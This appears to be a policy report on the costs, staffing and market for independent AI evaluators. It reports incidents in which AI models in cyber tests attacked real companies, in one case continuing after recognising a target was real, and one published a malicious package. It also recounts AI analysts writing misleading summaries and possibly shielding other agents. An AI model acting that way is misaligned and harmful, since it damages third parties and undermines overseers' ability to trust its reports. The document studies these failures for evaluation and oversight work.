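METR doesn't publish what it spends on building tasks. The closest public price is the £459,000 that Britain's AI Security Institute agreed to pay Pattern Labs for a test plan and question sets. A large assessment needs several such sets. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)).

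METR also pays people to attempt tasks so that it can compare their times with a model's results. If N tasks each take a person t hours, and k people attempt each one at an hourly wage w, the cost is

C = N × k × w × t

Suppose an evaluator has 50 tasks, wants three people to try each, and pays them $100 an hour. These numbers are assumptions, since METR doesn't publish its own. The attempts would cost $30,000 if each task took two hours, $600,000 at 40 hours, and $3 million at 200 hours. A 200-hour task would also take each person five working weeks, far longer than most evaluators get before a release.

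The cost of human comparisons therefore rises in direct proportion to task length, and evaluators keep needing longer tasks to test new models. METR's best-known chart shows the time horizon doubling about every seven months over six years. If that continued and wages stayed the same, the cost of human comparisons at the limit of a model's ability would double every seven months too. An evaluator can save money by using one person per task, or by having experts estimate the time, but both make the resulting horizon less certain.

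### Computing

The best-documented computing cost is about $400,000 in free credits, which METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. If the three investigators had worked full time from their first visit on July 29 until publication on August 26, they would have earned $66,000 to $116,000 at METR's research pay rates. At list prices, computing therefore cost roughly three to six times as much as the investigators' pay.

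That ratio is unusual, because few assessments involve so much reading by AI agents. But ordinary capability tests can also be expensive, since finding a model's limits takes a large token budget. When the AI Security Institute raised its token budget from 10 million to 100 million, each attempt could cost ten times as much. Building a custom scaffold for every task and every model would be the best way to find a model's limits, but OpenAI considers this impractical for now.

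### Keeping attackers out

In March 2026 a METR researcher put an app, written largely by AI, on a personal cloud server. The app was supposed to require a login, but a flaw silently disabled that requirement. An attacker found the server and got an API key by asking an AI agent running on it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, according to METR (2026).

METR took so long to notice partly because its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. The credits were also free, so no bill arrived and no spending limit applied. Woollacott (2026) pointed out in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that other organisations might not have been so lucky. An evaluator paying for its own tokens would have lost about two years of a researcher's salary.

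The attacks in May disrupted METR's work more directly. METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out what the attackers had reached. In the same period, an outside security researcher found a bug in METR's public transcript viewer that could have exposed unpublished results. Some of these results came from sensitive models and should not have been in that database. METR found no sign that the attackers had used the bug.

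METR has since hired a security lead, bought more help from its consultants and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. It has not published the cost. If both employees earned what METR offers its cloud engineer, their salaries would total between $571,000 and $857,000 a year, before the consultants' fees. A 35-person organisation can afford that, but the same two jobs would add 40% to the headcount of a five-person team.

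### Keeping models in

Evaluators also have to stop the models they test from harming anyone outside the test. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

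All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. Claude's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

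In the most serious incident, Irregular's fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It extracted passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs the model eventually identified the system as real, but it did not stop for that reason.

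In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

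Six runs, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding any of them, so monitoring has to cover every run. The two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an obvious interest in that reading, which fits poorly with the fact that Opus 4.7 carried on against a system it had identified as real. But Anthropic candidly acknowledges that either company could have caught the problem by checking the internet connections beforehand or watching the logs during the tests. It concludes that evaluators' infrastructure needs the same hardening and monitoring as a laboratory's own.

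Neither company has published the cost of those improvements. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and it later added real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes, the sealed environments where models run (eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026)). Irregular specialises in this kind of testing and has raised far more money than most evaluators, yet it missed the open connection. A small non-profit would find constant monitoring harder to afford. The expense will also grow as models improve, because stronger models are better able to use an open connection to break into other people's computers.

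### Negotiation

METR hired a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to help structure and negotiate the Frontier Risk Report agreements with four companies. The firm did not disclose its fee, but the timetable suggests how much work is needed beyond the tests themselves. The assessment window closed on March 16, and METR spent the next nine weeks writing its reports and agreeing with the companies on what it could disclose, before publishing on May 19.

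METR described the process as having "no established template", so a second round should take less negotiation, though perhaps not less redaction.

| Cost | Public figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | $285,548 to $503,116 per person a year | METR's advertised base salary |
| Incident investigators | $402,048 to $578,583 per person a year | METR's advert, quoted by Ottenheimer |
| Building tasks | £459,000 for a test plan and question sets | British contract with Pattern Labs; no figure from METR |
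| Human comparison runs | None | $30,000 to $3 million in the example above |
| Computing | About $400,000 | METR's estimate for the Hugging Face investigation |
| Security | None for a full programme | Two specialists would cost $571,000 to $857,000 a year at METR's cloud engineering rates |
| Negotiation | None | An outside law firm, plus part of the nine weeks between testing and publication |

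### Six people for four months

A team of six, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, would put in two person-years of work over four months. At METR's advertised salary range, their pay would come to between $571,000 and $1.01 million. Apollo may pay less, so this is an estimate of what such a project would cost METR.

Benefits, managers, lawyers and security would raise the total to between $0.74 million and $1.5 million, assuming these overheads add 30% at the low end and 50% at the high end. If the team also used as much computing as the Hugging Face investigators did, which is another assumption, the whole assessment would cost roughly $1.1 million to $1.9 million. Any new tests would cost extra.

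The number of assessments an organisation can complete in a year is

A = S × r × u / W

where S is its total staff, r is the share who carry out assessments, u is the share of their time that goes to this work, and W is the number of person-years each assessment takes. With 35 staff and two person-years per assessment, the absolute maximum is 17.5. Reaching it would require every accountant and policy specialist to test models all year, with nobody developing new methods.

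METR hasn't published what share of its staff are evaluators or how much of their time they spend on assessments. If half the staff were evaluators and spent two-thirds of their time on assessments, METR could do about six a year. If a third were evaluators and spent half their time on them, it could do about three. An organisation of METR's size could therefore probably assess Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at this depth once a year, but not twice.

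METR's own industry-wide exercise was lighter. METR says in one of its adverts that it spent three months on it. If half the staff worked only on this for that time (again an assumption), the exercise took a little over four person-years, or about one per company. At that rate, a 35-person organisation could assess six to twelve companies a year. But METR was also building its procedures from scratch, and it would not have learned as much about any one company as six people could in four months.

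### What Apollo has managed so far

Apollo Research's dated list of its contributions to system cards is the best public record of one evaluator's output. It had 18 entries by October 13, 2026.

| Developer | 2024, from August | 2025 | 2026, to October 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 2 | 1, which Apollo declined to assess formally |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 1 |
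| Total | 3 | 7 | 8 |

At the pace of its first nine and a half months, 2026 would end with about ten entries, compared with seven in 2025. But the effort behind each entry varies a good deal. GPT-4.5 got six evaluations in February 2025 and GPT-5 got 26 that August, and some entries cover two models.

Apollo has kept up with OpenAI's releases much better than with any other developer's. No agreed list of frontier releases exists, but a partial count shows the gap. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 also came out in 2026, and neither is on Apollo's list of eight models. Adding them makes ten, of which Apollo formally assessed seven. The true share is lower, because this count leaves out Chinese developers and probably some other American releases.

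Apollo's tests cover only some of a model's risks. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming and deception, laboratory experiment planning, and offensive hacking. Each takes different expertise, so the speciality with the least capacity limits how many releases outsiders can examine fully.

The longer embedded assessments cannot keep up with model releases. The five OpenAI models on Apollo's 2026 list came out about seven and a half weeks apart on average. A four-month assessment that began with GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5 would have ended in early June, weeks after GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 went on sale.

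An embedded team can periodically assess the whole company, as in the Frontier Risk Report, instead of writing a separate report on each model. A company's monitoring systems and training methods usually outlast any one model, so one assessment can inform judgements about several. Between assessments, however, a new model may behave in ways that nobody outside the company has examined. Short tests before each release and a longer assessment once or twice a year would cover more than either alone, but would require staff for both.

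### Researchers with other offers

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider that she would ideally make the team many times larger. She said METR can raise the money but is limited by the supply of qualified people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, would like the whole field to be ten times its current size. He said the shortage already restricts the questions METR can study, particularly about how models reason internally (金融界).

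METR's salaries are close to those at the laboratories, but as a non-profit it has no shares to give. Its president, Chris Painter, thinks more laboratory employees might join anyway if evaluators had a clear role in regulation. METR could instead pay more cash, but giving each of 35 people another $200,000 would cost $7 million a year. Many of the new recruits might also come from Apollo, SecureBio or a government institute, which would add staff to METR but not to the field.

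Despite the shortage, METR reported in June that it had strong interest from candidates, had hired researchers from top doctoral programmes and had moved some of its best contractors into permanent jobs. This hiring is consistent with Barnes's complaint, since she wants several times more people and new doctoral graduates still need guidance from someone experienced. Senior researchers have less time for assessments while they are training new staff.

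METR's job adverts suggest that it is already making trade-offs. In March, during the industry-wide exercise, it listed its research stream on measuring capabilities as "currently paused" (METR) and was hiring mainly for the stream that runs evaluations. METR gave no reason for the pause, but an organisation with plenty of senior staff would have less need to choose between the two.

### Tests that models outgrow

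A test stops being useful for measuring ability once models pass nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. In 2026, METR described its time horizon tests as "close to saturation" and expected to start running their replacement in 6 to 18 months.

The seven-month doubling time gives a rough idea of how long a new set of tests will last. If its longest tasks take people L hours, and the best model has a horizon of h hours, the model's horizon will reach the longest tasks after

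T = 7 × log₂(L/h) months

If the best model's horizon doubles every seven months, tests whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon stay useful for 14 months. Making those tasks eight times the horizon adds only seven months, and the human comparison runs for them cost twice as much. Over the 6 to 18 months METR expected to need for its replacement tests, the horizon would grow by a factor of between 1.8 and 6, so the designers have to write tasks for models that do not exist yet.

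Assessments also cost more when tests become outdated quickly. If a set of tests costs $1 million to build and an evaluator can use it on ten models, building it adds $100,000 to the cost of each assessment. If models become too capable for the tests after four assessments, it adds $250,000. A developer releasing a model every two months would reach that point in eight months.

Saturation has already weakened one company's safety argument. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests by the time it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, so the company fell back on a survey of just 16 staff, which METR criticised.

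Apollo has reached the same point with sabotage tests. Gemini 4 Argon scored near the maximum, which left Apollo less confident that it knew the limits of the model's abilities. Developing harder tests takes skilled people as well as money, and the best-qualified people are often busy assessing the latest release.

### Laboratories, clearances and short notice

The cheapest biological tests are written questions, which measure knowledge. To find out whether AI helps a beginner do dangerous laboratory work, researchers need a suitable laboratory, supervisors, a harmless substitute for the real pathogen and volunteers who can spend weeks on the work. An evaluator cannot assemble all this between receiving a model and its release. Testing whether a model can plan an experiment, as outside evaluators did for GPT-5, is a practical compromise but provides less evidence about whether the experiment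 would succeed.

Some weapons questions involve classified information, so the people who write or grade them need security clearances, which governments grant on their own schedule. METR also treats any model under government access restrictions as sensitive and blocks most of its researchers from accessing it. These rules are sensible, but they prevent an evaluator with 35 employees from moving all of them onto the most urgent test.

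Short notice wastes capacity in a less obvious way. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo had worked on both. Suppose ten releases a year arrive at random and each needs a week of testing by the same specialists. They would be busy for only ten weeks of the year, yet the chance that any given release overlaps with another is

1 − e^(−10 × 14/365) ≈ 32%

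because a clash occurs whenever another test starts within seven days on either side. If each test takes four weeks, which is the European code's 20 business days, the chance rises to about 78%. Real releases may cluster even more, since rivals sometimes respond to each other.

An evaluator can handle these clashes by keeping spare staff, who will be idle or doing other research in quiet months, or by shortening its tests. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory could prevent much of the problem at little expense by telling evaluators its planned release dates a month or two ahead, though these dates are commercially sensitive and often slip.

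### What AI tools can take over

Software already does most of the routine work of running a test. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale in the cloud, free of charge, and at least one government unit has adopted it. Newcomers therefore don't have to build their own platform, but they still need engineers. METR itself has advertised for one to manage its Hawk installation.

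AI agents can do more than run tests. METR's assessment of the laboratories' models in early 2026 found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Evaluation includes both kinds of work. An agent can convert a benchmark to a new format or repair a broken container, and a person can quickly confirm that the result runs. Deciding which risks to test for and recognising a new form of cheating are harder to check. Models have improved considerably since then, so agents can probably now do some tasks that needed an expert at the time.

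The Hugging Face investigation is the most detailed account of what happens when evaluators delegate analysis as well. METR's agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages. METR found many of them hard to understand, and the most important findings were often missing. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

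Some of the mistakes concerned the behaviour under investigation. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI analyst to check the summary, it made the account worse by suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound too alarming, because other agents had approved the change.

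Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it was shielding other agents, although METR found no specific case of lying. An evaluator could reduce this risk by using another developer's model as the analyst, but few laboratories would let it send their confidential transcripts to a rival's model. An open-weight model run on the evaluator's own machines would avoid that problem, if it were good enough and the laboratory let the transcripts leave its premises.

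Ottenheimer cites these weaknesses in objecting to METR's cyberforensics job advert for someone who can build AI pipelines to sort transcripts and flag deception. He says this would automate a method that had just performed badly. His warning about quality is useful, but he offers no other way to read the material. METR says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. At this scale, the practical alternative to a flawed automated reading is usually to read a small sample, which can miss rare events entirely.

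Automation works best when the target is fairly concrete, as it was in Anthropic's search for break-ins. The search began on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day, too fast for people to have read the 141,006 transcripts themselves. A connection to an outside system leaves traces, and staff could check each suspicious run by hand. Scheming leaves no such clear trace, so a reviewer has to judge what the model intended from behaviour that may have an innocent explanation.

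Human judgement can also change the main result of an ordinary capability test, as when METR's reviewers roughly halved GPT-5.4's time horizon. A tool could have flagged suspicious runs for them, but an expert still has to decide whether a solution the task's author never considered is clever or dishonest.

Automation can increase the number of assessments only to a limited extent, because people have to check the AI's work and some tasks are not sped up. Suppose that running tests and reading transcripts take 70% of an evaluator's time, and AI makes this part ten times faster. The other 30%, spent choosing questions, interviewing staff and negotiating, stays the same. Each assessment then takes 37% as long as before, so the 35-person organisation in the earlier example could do 8 to 16 a year instead of 3 to 6. If people have to spend a third of the time saved on checking the AI's work,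 the figure falls to 5 to 10. All these percentages are assumptions. If 30% of the original work still depended on people, even instant testing and reading could not raise output by more than a factor of 3.3.

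## Whether the market can grow to cover severe risks

AI tools might double or triple how much work each evaluator can do, but someone still has to pay for the extra assessments. Few laws require AI labs to buy them. In the United States, the newest source of demand is a promise six companies made to the White House.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside testing by law. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but lets them do this themselves. Signatories to the Code of Practice also agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, the Act's term for harms on a very large scale. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is about as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

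The code creates customers, but they have a valid excuse not to buy when evaluators are scarce. A company can also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance with the Act in another way. The duty to get an assessment doesn't guarantee evaluators an income, because a free assessment by METR would presumably satisfy it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report how far they used outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by reporting that. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier version of the bill for yearly independent audits from 2030. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on disclosure, though it adds an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither law directly creates paying customers for evaluators.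 They may still prompt some companies to hire an evaluator to avoid embarrassment, and California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance elsewhere, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

A bill in Illinois would build on both laws by adding checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies. AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works, endorsed it in April, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Of these state measures, the bill would create the most paid work for auditors.

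Federal proposals would affect demand for outside evaluators in different ways. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would put advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy, making the government the main buyer of outside expertise. In April 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing a bill to override state AI laws, which could remove the duties in California and New York. Anthropic also circulated a draft, which Politico published in October. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Even if such a law brought evaluators more work, it would do little to ensure that they were good or that anyone acted on their findings.

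The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord on September 29. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) described it as formalising industry self-regulation.

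In December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Their minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until January 31, so an auditor could start before they have agreed on a minimum to check against. There is no deadline for finishing the audit.

The accord creates some customers, but not many. If each of the six companies bought one assessment a year on the scale of Apollo's at OpenAI, at an estimated $1.1 million to $1.9 million each, they would spend a total of about $7 million to $11 million a year. That is close to what METR probably pays its 35 staff.

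### Who gains from a good evaluation

Laboratories have reason to buy less testing than the public would want. An evaluation that uncovers a dangerous flaw protects millions of people who never paid for it, while the laboratory pays the fee and loses sales if the test delays a release.

Let b be the loss a laboratory expects to avoid because of an evaluation, c the fee, and L the profit it loses through delay. The laboratory gains from the evaluation only if

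b > c + L

Everyone else also gains, by an amount B. If the delay costs society about as much as it costs the company, the public should want the evaluation whenever

b + B > c + L

A company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so they receive only part of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe that would cost more than that. Suppose an evaluation lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, an expected saving of $100 million. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu), so its owners' share of the saving would be at most $14 million. If the fee is $1.5 million and the delay costs $20 million, the owners would lose money on the evaluation, even though its expected benefit to society is more than four times its cost. Apart from the valuation, these numbers are assumptions, but the gap exists whenever the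 possible harm is much larger than the company's value.

Competition widens the gap because when one laboratory delays a release for testing, some of its customers buy from a rival, so the delay can hurt the company more than it hurts society. A rule that made every laboratory wait would remove much of this disadvantage, which is a good argument for a legal requirement even when companies want to test more.

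Other private buyers are hard to find for tests of severe and rare risks. A hospital might pay to learn whether a model gives bad advice about drug doses, but it has little reason to pay to learn whether the model could help someone engineer a virus. It would bear only a tiny part of the harm and would benefit just as much if someone else paid for the test.

Donors have filled part of this gap. METR received donation commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough for dozens of four-month assessments if it had the staff. But donations do not automatically grow with the number of models or the harm those models could do.

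### Companies that pay for security

Enterprise AI security has no such shortage of customers. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts could lose its own money to a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The bank will pay to prevent this, as will thousands of other companies with similar systems.

Software also scales much better than assessments. Suppose six specialists spend four months on an assessment and earn one fee. If they instead built a monitoring tool and sold it to 100 companies for $100,000 a year each, they would bring in $10 million a year, and each additional sale would take little extra work. Apollo and Irregular already have investors who expect this kind of growth.

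Larger companies have been buying specialist firms that test or protect corporate AI systems. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming tools for developers.

These purchases don't necessarily harm safety. Accenture bought Faculty, which had worked for Britain's AI Security Institute, and Faculty now leads Accenture's evaluations at Anthropic. But the new owner decides what the specialists work on, and corporate customers mostly want protection against leaks and fraud. Some of that work also helps with severe risks, particularly those from hacking, but much of it does not.

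### Accenture at Anthropic

Consultancies could expand the field faster than anyone else because they already have large staffs. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, including red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, far more than any specialist evaluator is known to spend.

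Anthropic is paying for the evaluations directly. It acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said neither exists yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. The companies announced the partnership on September 18, the same day as the open letter that would rule out this kind of second relationship. That relationship is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own rule against operational dependence.

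Accenture's size may not protect it, because a partner or an office can depend on a client that the firm could afford to lose. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and selling it consulting. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue.

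A better defence is that Anthropic does not rely on Accenture alone. METR and SecureBio also evaluate its models, and Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture knows how large organisations use AI, which should help it find failures that a research group would miss. It would be much less convincing as the only judge of whether a model might scheme.

### Licensing the auditors

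If many new firms enter the field, buyers will need a way to tell which are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress set up after Enron's collapse to oversee accounting firms. This body could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a laboratory to shop for a lenient auditor.

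The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to test reliably for some of the worst risks. A licence based on today's methods could lead evaluators to keep using them when they are no longer adequate for newer models. It could also protect established firms, which would probably help write the rules, and reduce the supply of evaluators when the field most needs newcomers.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes using accreditation to endorse good evaluators without banning the rest, so an experimental group could still work. But laboratories could keep hiring unaccredited firms unless a law or a large customer insisted on accreditation. A sensible compromise would be to require licences that at first cover only security, independence and record-keeping, because regulators can judge these without settling how to measure scheming.

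Small evaluators may also need legal protection. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability could push these firms into exploitative contracts, and suggest that public bodies might temporarily take on some of that liability. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors from legal action if they act in good faith and follow established practices.

### A fund that assigns evaluators

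Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the smallest contribution would pay for at least five assessments on the scale of Apollo's.

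An independent non-profit would run the fund, set entry requirements for evaluators and reassign them to another company after a fixed period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel. The Gujarat pollution experiment supports assigning and paying auditors centrally.

The proposal's weakness is that the scheme would start as voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. The Forum's own report on third-party assessment supports it "in appropriate contexts", which leaves companies plenty of room to decline it. A company that disliked an evaluator could stop contributing or deny the evaluator access.

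A compulsory levy would solve the first problem, and the law could require companies to admit whoever the fund sent. A laboratory that rents its computing from a cloud provider may have little capital spending of its own, so a fair levy formula should count rented computing too. Rotating evaluators would face the same shortage of specialists in AI scheming as assigning them at random, and each new team would lose months learning how the company works. In its early years, such a fund might do more good by training evaluators than by commissioning as many assessments as it could afford.

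### Governments as customers

Governments can buy evaluations themselves, as Britain, the European Union and the United States already do on a small scale. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend grants, free computing power and public testing tools to attract more suppliers. They expect this support to be useful for two to four years, after which governments could focus on overseeing a private market.

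Public bodies could also negotiate access for evaluators. An evaluator would then have less to fear from publishing an embarrassing result, because a laboratory that refused access would have to explain why to a government agency. The agency would also see the contracts and could check whether evaluators were testing for the right risks.

Public budgets can shrink, and political priorities can change. Thurnherr and colleagues worry about relying on a single government institute, which is one reason they want several sources of funding. A multi-year programme with its own legal budget would be safer than the short contracts that governments have mostly offered so far.

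Governments can also create demand for audits through the AI they buy. Brundage and colleagues propose writing audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. Because developers want these contracts, this would create demand without a new regulator. But an agency that badly wants a model may ignore the rules. In April, the US National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk (Transformer). That dispute was not about audits, but agencies would be similarly tempted to ignore an audit requirement. Publishing every exemption would at least make the requirement harder to evade quietly.

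### Insurance

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 business owners then formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German organisations that now inspect cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurance could also pay for AI testing. Insurers would charge companies less if they passed a credible assessment, and companies would buy the assessments to get the discount.

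Insurance discounts for audited companies should work fairly well for ordinary losses. If an audit lowers the yearly chance of a $20 million data breach from 5% to 3%, it saves the insurer an average of $400,000 a year, enough to fund a worthwhile discount.

Insurance works much less well for catastrophes, because an insurer never pays more than the policy's limit. If a policy covers $1 billion, an assessment that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 saves the insurer only $10,000 in expected payouts. With $100 billion of cover, the saving would still be only $1 million, slightly less than the estimated cost of one embedded assessment. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to base prices on, and one widely used model could harm many of their customers at once.

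Koivula and Tlaie recognise that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents, and conclude that strong liability laws are necessary. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and require AI companies to hold explicit cover before selling to the state. Two contributors to that paper work at the AI Underwriting Company, which would presumably gain from such a rule. Liability and insurance could make companies more careful about moderate harms, but neither can make a company pay for damage far beyond its own value. Addressing the most severe risks would still require a levy, public money or donations.

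### When nobody has to act on the result

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think that outside evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that a test prevents harm only if somebody has to act on a bad result, and that no law reliably requires this. They think the money and talent spent on testing should have gone into winning such a law. They also object that evaluations shift the burden of proof to outsiders, who have to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe.

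The release of GPT-5.5 supports part of this argument. Britain's AI Security Institute broke the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The fix may have worked, but the public had only OpenAI's statement as evidence. Transformer concluded that such testing is of limited use if a company has no obligation to listen.

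The claim about displacement is harder to support. California and New York passed their laws while the evaluation field was growing, and audit supporters such as AVERI are campaigning for stronger laws. Legislators also need to know what a useful test looks like before they can require it. Congress did not require manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and it built on decades of weaker rules and experience. The White House Accord is better evidence for the critics, because Trump combined its promise of outside audits with the view that AI companies should police themselves. It is much less clear whether he would have accepted a law if there had been no auditors to point to.

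The critics are right that consequences matter as much as the number of tests. The harm an assessment can be expected to prevent is roughly

V = p × a × H

where p is the chance that it finds a serious problem, a is the chance that the company then acts, and H is the harm that acting would prevent. If companies act on 30% of serious findings, a law that raised this to 90% would triple the value of each assessment without a single new evaluator. Such a law would still need evaluators, since with nobody looking p would be close to zero.

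### Tests to leave to governments

A government institute can see classified information and has no product to sell to a laboratory. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out when these advantages matter. Their paper, *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could do black-box tests and audits of governance and security more efficiently. The public bodies might need hundreds of staff.

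Thurnherr and colleagues divide the work in more detail. They first ask who has the expertise, security clearances, model access and money to develop a particular test. Among those candidates, they prefer whoever can work fastest with enough independence, and they accept more conflicts of interest if others can easily verify the test. They would have governments test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because that test may need classified information and deep access to the model. For studies of whether public information from a model helps people with dangerous biology, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require AI companies to develop their own tests.

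They assume such human studies would be fairly cheap, which is doubtful for laboratory work. Their general division is still sensible, and Brundage and colleagues also favour a large role for private auditors. But Robert Trager contributed to all three papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

The deepest announced access to AI models has gone to private groups such as METR and Goodfire. Moving all such work to governments now would waste expertise that took years to build.

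It would also expose the tests to politics. The former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher Collin Burns was reportedly starting as director of the American institute, CAISI, when the Commerce Department changed its mind (Transformer). A future administration could just as easily tell the institute to stop looking for an inconvenient risk. Governments should therefore keep the tests that require secret information and let private evaluators duplicate the rest.

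### Cyber, biology and loss of control

Private firms have very different prospects in the three areas that worry governments and evaluators most.

| Risk | Who would pay without a mandate | What private evaluators lack | Best role for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Companies protecting their own systems, and laboratories | Classified knowledge of critical infrastructure and state attackers | Tests on the most sensitive targets |
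| Biological weapons | Donors and, to some extent, laboratories | Security clearances and enough specialists | Classified tests and funding for the rest |
| Loss of control | Mostly donors | Reliable methods and guaranteed access | Funding, legal access and a duty to act |

Cyber risk is the easiest severe risk for a market to cover. Businesses already pay people to attack their systems, so a laboratory can hire from a large profession. An attack also either works or fails, which makes a bad evaluator easier to spot. Thurnherr and colleagues note that governments and private firms both have expertise in this area, and that much of the necessary information is not classified. Laboratories have their own reason to buy red-teaming, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed recent incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The market does not cover threats to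 shared systems, such as power grids, because no single customer would pay to protect everyone who depends on them.

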